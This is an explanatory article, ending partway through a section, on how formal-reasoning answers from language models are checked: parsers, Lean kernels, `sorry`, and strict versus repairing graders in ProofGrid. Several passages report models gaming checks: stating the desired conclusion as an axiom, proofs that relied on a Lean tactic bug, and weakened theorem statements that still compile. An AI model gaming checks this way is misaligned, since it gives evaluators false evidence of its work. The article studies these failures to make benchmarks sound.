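# Format correctness and logical validity in evaluating language models on formal reasoning

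## What makes a formal answer well formed, valid and faithful

Many tests of reasoning require a language model to answer in a formal language, which has exact rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences. The model may have to write a proof in a system of logic, translate English into logical formulas, describe a planning problem for a planning program, or state a theorem for a proof assistant such as Lean. Because the rules are exact, evaluators can run a checker, which is any program that accepts or rejects a formal output, over thousands of answers and count how many it accepts. The checker may be a parser, a proof checker or a compiler, and what the count measures depends on which one is used. A parser tests only whether the symbols are in a permitted order, not whether the argument is valid or whether a formula means the same as the English sentence it translates.

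An output is *well formed* if it obeys the grammar or template that the task prescribes, whatever its content. A proof or proof step is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises under the rules of the logic. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the informal statement it translates. The first two notions come from logic, which Shapiro and Kouri Kissel (2018) describe as typically consisting of a language together with a deductive system, a theory of meaning, or both. Faithfulness lies partly outside the formal system because it relates a formula to a sentence of ordinary language. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* and treat it as a requirement beyond compilation.

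### The ladder of properties

For a proof, these notions spread out into five properties, roughly in the order in which an evaluator can test them:

1. The output parses.
2. It type-checks, or fits the template.
3. Each step follows.
4. The proof arrives at the target statement, the one it is supposed to establish.
5. The target statement means what the question asked.

Parsing and type-checking are easy to confuse. Stanford's *First-Order Translation Checklist*, a handout for students of logic, explains the difference by analogy with programming. Variables stand for objects, while a predicate such as Person(p) yields a truth value. A student who tries to translate "everyone owns at least one cute puppy" by setting Person(p) equal to OwnerOf(…) has compared a truth value with an object. The brackets match, but the formula breaks the typing rules, much as a program does when it compares text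 with a number.

Some tasks also prescribe a layout. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) require an answer in three headed parts: the axioms used, their simplified forms, and the derivation. They count an output with all three parts as correctly formatted, but note that this doesn't guarantee anything about the content. Their test for the derivation is stricter, since a step is correct only if its conclusion follows from its premises and each premise is either given or the result of a step already validated. Most of the problems in the next example come from the requirement on premises.

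### A well-formed step that does not follow

Suppose the premises are "B implies C" and "A", and the target is C. A model writes: "C, by modus ponens on B implies C and B." Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". In NDL, the small proof language of Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, the line looks like this:

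`C BY mp on (B ==> C), B`

The NDL checker keeps an *assumption base*, the set of formulas available at the current point in the proof. It starts with the premises and grows with each derived conclusion. A temporary hypothesis belongs to it only while its subproof is open. Modus ponens succeeds if the first formula is a conditional, the second matches its "if" part, and both are in the assumption base. The line above has the right shape, but the checker rejects the step because B is neither a premise nor something the model has derived.

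A hurried reader can miss this error because C does follow from "B implies C" and B together. Here, however, B has not been given or proved. A *countermodel*, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false, shows that the argument is invalid. Let A be true and let B and C be false. Then "B implies C" is true because its "if" part is false, and A is true, but C is false. Rewriting the argument in different notation would not make it valid.

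Now replace the premise "A" with "A and B", and let the model write two lines:

`B BY right-and on (A & B);`

`C BY mp on (B ==> C, B`

The first line derives B from "A and B", and the second applies modus ponens, this time using B. The reasoning is complete and sound, but the bracket after the second C is missing, and a strict parser stops there without evaluating the inference. A pass/fail tally therefore counts this output the same way as the earlier one.

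The error messages are more informative. Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort most failures into syntax errors, such as unbalanced brackets; structural errors, where a rule receives the wrong number or form of arguments; and logic errors, where a step relies on a formula that is not in the assumption base. A missing bracket can also change what a formula means. The Stanford checklist has a formula for "there is a movie featuring both Emma Stone and Ryan Gosling" that lacks the outer pair of brackets. Under the handout's conventions, "there is an m" then covers only "m is a movie" and leaves the later mentions of m unbound, so anyone repairing the formula has to decide what the writer meant.

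Even a better grammar check cannot catch the missing premise, because exactly the same line would be a correct step if B were among the premises. The step is valid only if the available premises entail the conclusion, meaning that C is true in every situation in which those premises are all true.

A proof checker also works by matching symbols, but it has more to match against. We can trust its matches because of a soundness theorem, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou state for NDL: if the checker derives p from an assumption base, then the assumption base entails p. The converse, completeness, is that if an assumption base entails p, some NDL proof of p exists. Neither property implies that the conclusion of a rejected proof doesn't follow from its premises. For example, C follows from "B implies C" and "A and B", but a model that applies modus ponens without first deriving B from "A and B" has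 written a faulty proof of C.

A proof can also be valid at every step without proving what the task required. For example, "A or B" follows from "B implies C" and "A", but a proof that ends there is incomplete if the target was C.

### Proof assistants, kernels and solvers

A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written by people or models. The one used in most recent benchmarks for language models is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users usually build a proof from *tactics*, short commands that transform the current goal, for instance by rewriting one side of an equation. The tactics produce a detailed proof object. Because tactics can be elaborate and may contain bugs, a small core program called the *kernel* checks that object against the rules of the logic.

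According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the kernel checks only one exact piece of formal text, relative to the system's logic, axioms and trusted implementation, and a particular version of its libraries. It does not check whether the formal theorem matches the intended one.

Lean code can compile even when a proof is missing, because Lean accepts a placeholder called `sorry`. The manual of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, describes it as a temporary stand-in for an unfinished proof, which lets the author keep a syntactically correct skeleton. Someone can state "2 + 2 = 5" as a theorem, put `sorry` in place of the proof, and get a warning instead of an error. The placeholder relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which according to the Lean reference manual "can be used to prove anything". To check for it, the manual recommends a command that lists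 every axiom a theorem depends on. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete somewhere, possibly in an earlier result that the theorem uses.

Evaluators also use `sorry` legitimately when the task is only to translate a statement. The model can write the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and successful compilation then shows that the statement is well typed. A compile rate may therefore count accepted statements or accepted proofs, which are very different achievements because a false statement compiles as easily as a true one.

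Solvers and automated theorem provers do their own searching. A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver, such as Z3, also handles subjects such as arithmetic. To test whether a conclusion follows, the evaluator gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no situation makes all of them true, the conclusion follows. If the solver finds such a situation, it is a countermodel. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses Z3 in a similar way to verify arguments, and to test whether two formulas are equivalent, so that a model can choose a different but equivalent formula.

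In first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", a search for a proof of a formula that is not valid may run forever, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A solver timeout therefore doesn't show whether a formula is valid. Rabern and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their formulas to two variables, a fragment in which a procedure can always reach an answer.

### A well-formed translation that means something else

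*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) defines autoformalization as automatically generating formal statements that capture the meaning of a natural-language sentence.

Take "every student who passed was registered". With ∀x for "for everything x", ∧ for "and" and → for "implies", a faithful version is:

∀x ((Student(x) ∧ Passed(x)) → Registered(x))

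Put "and" in place of "implies" and the formula becomes:

∀x (Student(x) ∧ Passed(x) ∧ Registered(x))

The second formula parses and its types fit, but it means that everything is a student who passed and was registered. The Stanford checklist recommends testing such formulas on Mount Everest. Because the mountain is not a student, it is a counterexample to the second formula but not to the first.

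The harm the error does depends on whether the formula is a premise or the conclusion to be proved. As a premise, the wrong version is too strong, because it entails everything the right version does and also that Mount Everest passed. A model can reason validly from it and reach conclusions that the English premise doesn't support. The model can also reach the expected answer, in which case comparing answers won't reveal the error. As a conclusion, the wrong version can't be proved by any sound argument from true premises about students, because the argument would have to establish that a mountain was registered.

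A valid proof can rest on an unfaithful translation, and a model can also translate every premise faithfully and then rely on a statement it was neither given nor had proved. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, therefore treat validity and faithfulness as independent properties. They call a proof valid if Lean's kernel accepts it, and a formalization faithful if its axioms preserve the content of the original premises.

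Faithfulness is the harder of the two to define, because a sentence may have several good translations. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives a simple example in which x > 0 is faithful to "x is positive" and x < 0 is not. But people sometimes say "positive" when they mean "not negative", and then x ≥ 0 is also reasonable. Brunello and colleagues show that the choice of vocabulary matters even when the sentence seems clear. "Every student passed some exam" can become a formula that relates students to exams, one that uses the single predicate PassedSomeExam, or one that mentions sufficient grades. All three can be right, though only the last has the vocabulary to express a later sentence about grades.

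The names in a formula do not fix its meaning either. Renaming Cube(x) to P(x) throughout leaves the logic unchanged, so whether a formula is faithful is a definite question only when a key pairs each symbol with an English phrase. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) concludes that an original statement cannot be compared automatically with its formalization, because ordinary mathematical prose has no formal definition. A solver can compare two formulas, but it cannot check either one against the English.

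### Who writes the target

How hard it is to ensure faithfulness depends on who writes the target statement. In one arrangement, the evaluator provides a formal theorem and the model supplies only the proof. The Lean reference manual describes a tool for this called comparator. The evaluator writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the file. As the manual notes, this check still assumes that the trusted file contains no human error, but a reviewer can inspect that file once and then use it for every model.

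In the other arrangement, the model writes the target. Kim and colleagues give a model premises and a conclusion in English, and in a single pass it defines the predicates, writes the axioms, states the theorem and proves it. Because the kernel checks the proof against axioms that the model chose, the model can list the desired conclusion as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, a case Kim and colleagues illustrate. A reviewer therefore has to read every output, including its axioms.

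An evaluator who sets up such a test has three questions to answer. One is whether to count malformed output as a failure, repair it and grade the reasoning, or set it aside. Failing the answer with the missing bracket seems harsh, but the movie formula shows that repairing an answer can mean doing some of the model's work.

What a checker's acceptance proves depends on who wrote the target statement. If the evaluator fixed the target and the proof uses no axioms beyond those allowed, acceptance proves that the target follows from the allowed axioms. If the model wrote the target, acceptance proves only that the model's statement follows from whatever axioms the proof used.

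The evaluator must also decide how to report the result. If 60 of 100 outputs are well formed and 45 of those are correct, the success rate is 75% among the well-formed outputs and 45% among all of them. A reader given only one of these rates cannot work out the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore want reports to list the targets attempted, the outputs the checker rejected, and the denominator used for every aggregate.

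## The case for letting the machine checker decide

The simplest rule for an evaluator is to count an output if and only if the checker accepts it as written. The evaluator doesn't repair brackets or give credit for a proof that almost works. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) applies this rule to 100 problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics. A model receives each problem in English and must prove a matching Lean theorem, which is also provided. Vals AI considers this more objective than grading written solutions because an answer "either compiles or it does not".

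Letting the checker decide means giving credit to every answer it accepts and to none it rejects. A soundness theorem supports only giving credit to accepted answers, so refusing credit to rejected ones needs a separate defence. Supporters of strict checking argue that it removes the grader's discretion, that obeying a stated notation is part of reasoning, and that other software cannot use a malformed answer.

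### A theorem the model cannot change

When the evaluator fixes the theorem in advance, any proof that Lean's kernel accepts is valid, assuming that Lean's logic is sound and the kernel implements it correctly. How the model found the proof doesn't matter. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, says that users don't need to trust even an arbitrarily complex tactic. Leonardo de Moura makes the same point in his talk *Lean*: "You don't need to trust me, or my automation."

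A reviewer also doesn't have to check the lemmas that the model invents, only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. In *ProofVMM*, a scheme for grading how much a Lean project has established, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) point out that a bizarre or trivial lemma cannot make the main theorem false once the kernel has accepted the complete proof.

Machine checking matters most for very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with the AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17.4 million lines. As Mickus and Petkevičius recount, the people verifying it confirmed that the statement and its definitions matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, then ran independently written checkers over the full proof instead of reading every lemma.

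The argument works only if the evaluator makes sure that the model proved the theorem it was given. Compilation alone doesn't show this, because Lean lets users define their own notation, tactics and axioms. *AXLE* (2026), a set of cloud tools for Lean, therefore has one command that compiles a file and a stricter one that also compares its theorems with a separate file of statements. The algebra benchmark *FATE* (2025) compares the text before it runs Lean. The original definitions and lemmas must appear unchanged and in the same order, and the main theorem must match. A model that reorders two definitions fails even if the change makes no mathematical difference.

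Kernels can have bugs too. On July 28, 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted, even when the evaluator used comparator. According to the release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an external checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

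Models have also benefited from a bug outside the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a search tactic in older versions of Lean that could report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The Lean manual now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with several independent kernels. These failures weaken the guarantee but don't make it useless, because once developers fix a bug, anyone can rerun the old proofs and see which ones fail.

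A more common problem is that the evaluator's theorem is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic tests on 13 overlapping versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as theorems with counterexamples. They corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. A theorem that is too weak makes the task easier instead. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 because the formal version was easier than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

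In such cases the accepted proofs are still valid, but the score no longer measures success on the intended problems. Vals AI had Lean experts write its statements, which then went through a second review. *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026) guarantees that every task compiles and treats faithfulness separately, with a manual comparison for the statements most likely to be wrong.

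### A verdict that anyone can rerun

Without a formal checker, somebody usually has to read the proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that no known algorithm can reliably judge an arbitrary proof in ordinary language. Expert graders can, but they can't grade thousands of proofs. Measuring how much a proof resembles a reference proof is also unreliable, since one theorem may have many quite different proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed their benchmark, ProofGrid, so that grading would be mechanical and reproducible, with no human or LLM judge.

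A mechanical verdict also helps when people disagree. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) relayed a request from Elliot Glazer for standalone files stating open problems. If somebody then claimed a solution, others could paste it into an online editor and point to the compile error, the altered theorem or the extra axiom. Rute had doubts about how often this would be needed, but the example shows that a sceptic can reject a bad claim without being an expert on the subject.

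Someone still has to decide what the checker may accept. Lean has a tactic called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and takes the result as true, so the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. Vals AI used to reject such proofs but later accepted them, because its instructions to models had prohibited only new axioms and, in its view, the tactic doesn't introduce any. The change affected the results of seven models by one problem each. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to ban the tactic or restrict it carefully. The same file can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another, but each benchmark applies its rule equally to every model, which is still a large improvement on a grader whose standards shift from one answer to the next.

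Reproducing a verdict requires the same software, and sometimes a similar machine. The benchmark miniF2F has at least five widely used versions, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that papers often omit the version. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a long calculation that passed Lean's kernel in two and a half minutes but then exhausted the computer's memory while Lean was saving the result, so under their rules it did not count as fully verified.

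Strict checking gives reproducible scores and reliably records when a model has not submitted an acceptable proof, but the reason may have little to do with mathematics or logic. ProofBench gives a model 40 turns, during which it can search Mathlib and test code, and grades only what the model formally submits. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% even though nearly all the proofs it submitted were correct, because it usually ran out of turns before submitting one. Vals AI acknowledges that comparisons near the bottom of its table largely reflect this problem.

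### Learning the notation as part of the reasoning

One DeepSeek model, writing a proof in NDL, tried to obtain C from "A and C" with this line:

`C BY left-and on (A & C)`

The model used `left-and` to derive C from "A and C", but that rule extracts the left part of a conjunction, which is A. The model needed `right-and`. A lenient grader might accept the step because C does follow from "A and C". Arkoudas and Batzoglou see such steps as a failure of abstraction, in which the models have learned what the rules are for but haven't mastered exactly what each one does.

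They extend the point to plain notation. The full description of NDL takes only a few pages, and the prompt includes worked examples. NDL also uses familiar conventions, with curly braces to mark scope, semicolons between steps and brackets around formulas, as do many languages that are very common in the models' training data. Psychologists use the term *near transfer* for applying a skill in a situation very similar to the one where it was learned, as when someone who has only driven a Toyota Camry drives a Honda Accord. A model that leaves brackets unbalanced, or writes part of its proof inside a comment that the checker skips, has failed at near transfer.

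ProofGrid is meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar material, without help from memorised facts. In any test of that kind, a model must understand the rules before it can make deductions. On this view, a model that cannot follow a few clearly stated rules has failed at something the test was designed to measure.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou present the opposite view as well. The models had seen almost no NDL during training, and even a brilliant logician would probably make mistakes in a new formal language at first. They therefore also graded proofs after repairing minor slips, which raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average.

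Arkoudas and Batzoglou's data offer some support for treating the slips as informative. Across 24 models, the correlation between accuracy and the number of slips the checker had to repair was −0.52, so less accurate models tended to need more repairs. But the checker repaired misused rules as well as punctuation, and better training in general could explain both higher accuracy and fewer slips. They also concede that breaking the syntax is not, strictly speaking, a failure of logical inference. Their argument justifies failing the output in a test of whether a model can work in a new formal system, but not reporting that the inference was invalid.

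The argument also applies only to notations that can be fully described in a prompt. Lean has thousands of tactics and library results, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that models need heavy training on it before they can write it correctly. The best models have evidently had enough, since four systems had perfect scores on ProofBench by late October 2026. But a weaker model may write bad Lean because it is unfamiliar with the language, so its errors are poorer evidence of whether it can learn stated rules than a misplaced bracket in NDL would be.

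### Programs that read the output

A more practical reason to reject malformed answers is that the next program may be unable to read them. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models to return answers to mathematics problems in JSON, a common data format. Their main score counts an answer only if it is correct and has the required structure. They describe a correct answer that the next program cannot read as "operationally equivalent to a wrong answer".

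The same is true of much formal output. A planner cannot make a plan from a problem description it cannot parse, and a Lean file will not build if it imports a lemma that doesn't compile. This argument, unlike the argument from soundness, also covers translation tasks. But it only supports refusing credit for malformed answers, since a planner will also accept a well-formed description of the wrong problem.

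The practical argument also assumes that nobody can change the program that receives the answer. GPT-4o put its JSON inside code-block markers, so the strict parser couldn't read any of its answers, but a more forgiving parser recovered the right answer in nearly every case. An engineer who controls the software can often add a step to remove the markers. If no program will use the output and the evaluator only wants to know how well the model reasons, the argument doesn't apply.

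### Why autoformalization uses the compile rate

When a model translates a statement into Lean, there is usually no fixed answer to compare its output with. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) calls the compile rate the standard metric for autoformalization. The metric is attractive for a benchmark like theirs, which contains about 52,000 definitions, theorems, exercises, examples and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks, many of which need concepts that may not have been formalized yet. Writing a reference translation for each would be an enormous job, but a compiler can test a model's version without one.

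Even a reference translation would not settle every case, because two different translations can both be right. One exercise in the ProofNet benchmark concerns "perfect" sets. When the benchmark's creators wrote the Lean version, Mathlib had no such concept, so they described a set that is closed and equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses the definition of `Perfect` that Mathlib has since added. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that a mathematician would use the two interchangeably, but in Lean somebody first has to prove that they are equivalent. A test that compared a translation's text with the reference would reject a good translation that used the other version, whereas the compile rate treats both alike.

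Judging faithfulness directly costs more and introduces its own errors. The most accurate LLM judge that Patel and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2, agreed with human labels on 80% of theorem-like statements and 86% of definitions. They used an open model for their main experiments, partly because it was cheaper.

Compilation is also difficult. No system in the paper's main experiments got more than 29% of its translations to compile. A translation that doesn't compile cannot be a usable formal statement, so the compile rate is an upper limit on the share of correct translations. It is much less reliable for ranking models. Kimina 7B had the highest compile rate on theorem-like statements, 27.3%, but only 2.3% of its outputs both compiled and passed the faithfulness judge. ReForm 8B had a compile rate of 19.0%, but 9.8% of its outputs passed both checks.

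### When the model writes the target

Naskręcki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, describes the kernel as "the sole referee" when a human sets the target and AI helps find the proof. He does not give the kernel that role in translating statements, since there is nothing to prove and the hard part is keeping the translation faithful.

Adding a proof doesn't solve the problem. Mickus and Petkevičius illustrate this with the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all real numbers a and b that are at least 0. Suppose a model writes the theorem with the condition that a and b are at least 1. The new statement compiles, and the model can prove it without `sorry` or extra axioms. The kernel's verdict is as trustworthy as before, but it applies to a weaker theorem, which leaves out every pair in which either number is below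 1. If the evaluator had supplied the original formal statement, comparing the two would have caught the change. If there is only an English version, somebody has to notice that "at least 0" has become "at least 1".

The same weakness affects longer projects in which a model chooses its own intermediate goals. Mickus, the first author, spent two days directing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on an unsolved problem about fast multiplication. The model produced 21 theorems that passed the checks, with no `sorry` and only standard axioms. A count of accepted theorems would have recorded all 21 as successes, although two described a data layout that the project did not use and none helped to close the remaining gap in the main proof.

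## The case for repairing slips of notation before judging the logic

A strict checker can reject a sound proof over a missing bracket, so a low strict score can make a model look worse at logic than it is. An evaluator who wants to measure reasoning could fix slips of notation first and then grade the corrected proof. To measure the effect, Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded every proof in one part of ProofGrid twice, once with the strict NDL checker and once with a version that repairs such slips.

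### Easy logic in an unfamiliar notation

This part of ProofGrid has 400 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In half of them, the model must derive a target from one or more premises. In the other half, the premises are made part of the target, so instead of deriving q from p, the model must prove "if p then q" with no premises. Each of the 24 models had to write a complete proof in NDL.

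Some of the formulas are long, but three quarters of the problems use at most three basic letters, such as A, B and C. Three letters can be true or false in only eight combinations, so the argument often needs only a few cases. At least one model found a correct proof for every problem, and 90% of the problems have a proof of 36 lines or fewer. Because the logic is easy and the notation is new to the models, errors of notation should stand out. The results may not apply to problems where finding the argument is the hard part.

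One example of what can go wrong is Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof of a long conditional whose "if" part joined four formulas with "and". Gemini's plan, written in English, was to separate the four formulas, then derive each half of the "then" part, using case analysis where a formula contained "or". The plan is correct, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the reasoning behind it impeccable.

In one proof, Gemini had to split a formula of the form P & Q & R. In NDL, "and" groups to the right, so this means P & (Q & R), and the rule `left-and` extracts P. Gemini treated it as (P & Q) & R and wrote that `left-and` had produced P & Q. The strict checker rejected the proof at that line. This is an error, because the prompt states the grouping rule, but P & Q follows from P & Q & R however the formula is grouped.

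### What the repairing checker forgives

The repairing checker starts with syntax. It inserts missing curly braces, adds or deletes semicolons, and turns square brackets into round ones. It also corrects a common misuse of the word `BY`. In NDL a formula must stand before `BY`, and the checker compares it with what the rule produces. Models often put a name there instead:

`C-or-not-A-to-not-B BY mp on left, antecedent`

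The checker rewrites the line in NDL's form for naming a result:

`C-or-not-A-to-not-B := mp on left, antecedent`

It then checks the repaired proof step by step but ignores certain errors in the use of rules. It treats p as interchangeable with "not not p", and "A and B" with "B and A". It also accepts `left-and` where the model needed `right-and`, and vice versa, and does the same for the paired rules for "or" and "if and only if".

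The checker still rejects a step whose conclusion does not follow from the formulas available at that point. It also rejects badly malformed steps, such as one that applies a rule for "and" to a formula whose main connective is "or".

A checker that tested only whether each conclusion follows would accept a one-line proof that stated the target, because every target in this task follows from its premises. The repaired score is meaningful only because the checker allows particular kinds of error and otherwise enforces NDL's rules.

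The checker repaired 649 syntax errors and 363 errors in the use of rules across 400 proofs by o4-mini, or about 2.5 errors per proof. Hermes-4's proofs needed nearly seven repairs each, while Claude Opus 4.5's needed only 41 in total.

### How much the scores change

The gain averaged 19 percentage points but varied widely, from 5 points to 39. The table gives the results for eight of the models. The last column shows the approximate share of rejected proofs that passed after repair, calculated from the rounded accuracies.

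| Model | Strict accuracy | Accuracy after repair | Gain in points | Rejected proofs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 14 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 34 | 85% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 27 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21% | 60% | 39 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 33% | 12 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 5 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% | 16% | 12 | 13% |

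The two DeepSeek models provide the strongest evidence for repair. They have the same strict score, but R1-0528 is 27 points ahead after repair. Repair can also reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 33% to R1-0528's 21% under strict checking, but 46% to its 60% after repair. The margins of error are about five points, so these differences are probably not due to chance. A strict score can therefore mislead someone who wants to know which model is better at finding proofs.

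Models in the middle of the range gained the most from repair. Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain this by dividing the task into finding a proof and writing it down correctly. Repair helps only with the writing. Weak models seldom find a proof, so fixing their notation helps little, and the best models already write most of their proofs correctly. Models in between often have the right idea but make mistakes when writing it down.

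The last column of the table supports this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o gained about the same number of points, but most of Claude's rejected proofs passed after repair, while very few of GPT-4o's did.

The gap between the two scores has also narrowed in newer models. It fell from 30 points for GPT-5 to 19 for GPT-5.1 and 14 for GPT-5.2, and from 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On logic this simple, repair matters much less for the best models than it did a few versions ago.

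### The errors that remain

Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort the proofs that still fail by the first error the repairing checker meets:

- *Syntax errors* too unusual to repair, such as a whole proof on one line with comments in the middle of it.
- *Formulas not in the assumption base*, the most clearly logical of the six types.
- *Malformed rule applications*, where a rule receives formulas of the wrong form.
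- *Malformed assumptions*, such as `assume A_and_B`, where the model gives a name instead of a formula.
- *Wrong conclusions*, where a rule produces a formula other than the one the model wrote, or the whole proof ends somewhere other than the target.
- *Unbound identifiers*, such as a reference to `premise-1` in a problem that has no premises.

Syntax errors are a minority of errors for most models, and Claude Opus 4.5 made none. Stronger models' first errors are more often logical, although these models fail too rarely for a detailed comparison. Looking only at the first error may also miss others, since many failed proofs, especially by weaker models, contain both syntax and logical errors.

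Some of these proofs fail because the plan was wrong. GPT-5 had to derive "A and C" from four premises, and the hard part was A. Its proof tried to get A from "not C or A" by considering each case. That requires showing that A holds even if C is false, but in that case the proof asserted A without deriving it. The repairing checker rejected the step because A was not in the assumption base.

The categories do not completely separate notation from logic. Grok 4 applied modus tollens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", to the formulas "B implies A" and "not B". Arkoudas and Batzoglou class this as a malformed application, somewhere between syntax and meaning. But concluding "not A" from those two formulas is a well-known fallacy, like inferring that the street is dry because it isn't raining.

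### Slips that may be mistakes in logic

The errors that the checker forgives raise the same difficulty. In one very easy problem, GPT-5.2 had to derive "A and B" from "B if and only if A" and B. It wrote:

`B-implies-A := right-iff on premise-1;`

According to the prompt, `right-iff` produces "A implies B" here. Read literally, the proof has "A implies B" and B, which do not entail A. GPT-5.2 needed `left-iff`, which gives "B implies A". The repairing checker ignores the difference.

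Forgiving the error seems fair because the name GPT-5.2 chose makes the intended step clear, and that step is valid. But the repair replaces a formula that does not support the next step with one that does. In a longer proof without such a clear name, a reader might not be able to tell whether the model had confused two rules or two directions of implication.

Ignoring double negation is safe in NDL, which uses classical logic. In intuitionistic logic, however, "not not p" does not in general imply p, so the same repair could turn an invalid proof into a valid one. Even the repair to `BY` is debatable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou count the error as one of syntax but remark that such a line suggests "deep conceptual confusion" about what `BY` does.

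The choice of which errors to repair affects the scores. The checker fixed 72 syntax errors in GPT-5's proofs and 274 errors in the use of rules. Together, these repairs raised GPT-5's accuracy from 62% to 92%, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fixing syntax. An evaluator who regards choosing the right rule as part of logic would need a third score, with only the syntax repaired.

### When the repairer writes the proof

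The repairing checker can also be too strict. In one proof of q from "p₁ or p₂", DeepSeek Reasoner showed that p₁ implies q and that p₂ leads to a contradiction. This is enough, because anything follows from a contradiction, but the checker rejected the proof because NDL's rule for cases requires both parts to end in q. Arkoudas and Batzoglou decided against repairing such errors because the checker would have to work out how the proof was meant to go and supply the missing steps itself. They therefore acknowledge that even the repaired scores may be too low.

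There is no reason for a tool built to produce finished proofs to stop at a slip of notation. Lu, Delaware and Zhang (2024), in *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to prove 579 theorems in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and classified 520 errors. In almost half, GPT-3.5 tried to apply a theorem or hypothesis whose conclusion didn't match the goal. The mismatch can be tiny, as when a model applies "m = n" to prove "n = m". Another 11% were redundant commands for introducing variables or assumptions, and 4% were misused bullets, the marks that separate the parts of a Coq proof.

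Lu and colleagues then built PALM, a tool that corrects bullets, renames variables, replaces unknown names with similar ones and looks for other ways to use a misapplied theorem. If those repairs fail, PALM passes the unfinished goal to CoqHammer, an automated prover. If CoqHammer fails too, PALM undoes more of the model's proof and tries again.

On 10,842 theorems, GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7%. It proved 6.5% with PALM's repairs but no backtracking, and 40.4% with the full tool. The small model Llama-3-8B proved seven theorems alone and 3,433 (31.7%) with PALM. That 31.7% is a useful measure of the combined system but very weak evidence of how well Llama reasons.

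In one example from the paper, GPT-3.5 tried to prove that a ≤ a × a for every integer a. It split the problem into zero, positive and negative numbers and proved the case of zero. PALM discarded GPT-3.5's attempts at the other two cases, and CoqHammer proved both. GPT-3.5 had split the problem well but had not proved the theorem.

Later work on Lean faces the same problem. *APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) first applies fixed rules to a model's proof, for instance to replace keywords from the obsolete Lean 3. It then replaces any parts that still fail with `sorry`, tries to fill the gaps with Lean's automated tactics, and prompts the model for new proofs of whatever remains. With this procedure, o4-mini's score on the miniF2F benchmark rose from 7.0% to 46.7%, and o3-mini's from 3.3% to 40.2%.

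The starting scores came from one attempt per problem, whereas APOLLO used an average of 15 attempts for o4-mini and 8 for o3-mini. With 32 attempts and no repair, o3-mini reached 24.6%. Ospanov and colleagues credit much of o4-mini's early improvement to the syntax rules and the automated tactics together. Their accuracy figures do not separate the two, so they do not show how many proofs failed only because of notation.

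### What counts as a slip in Lean

A model can be much more accurate in informal mathematics than in Lean. For *FATE*, mathematicians graded the informal arguments that models wrote before attempting a Lean proof. DeepSeek-R1's arguments were correct on 71 of 100 problems at the level of an honours or graduate algebra course. None of its Lean proofs passed, even with 64 attempts per problem.

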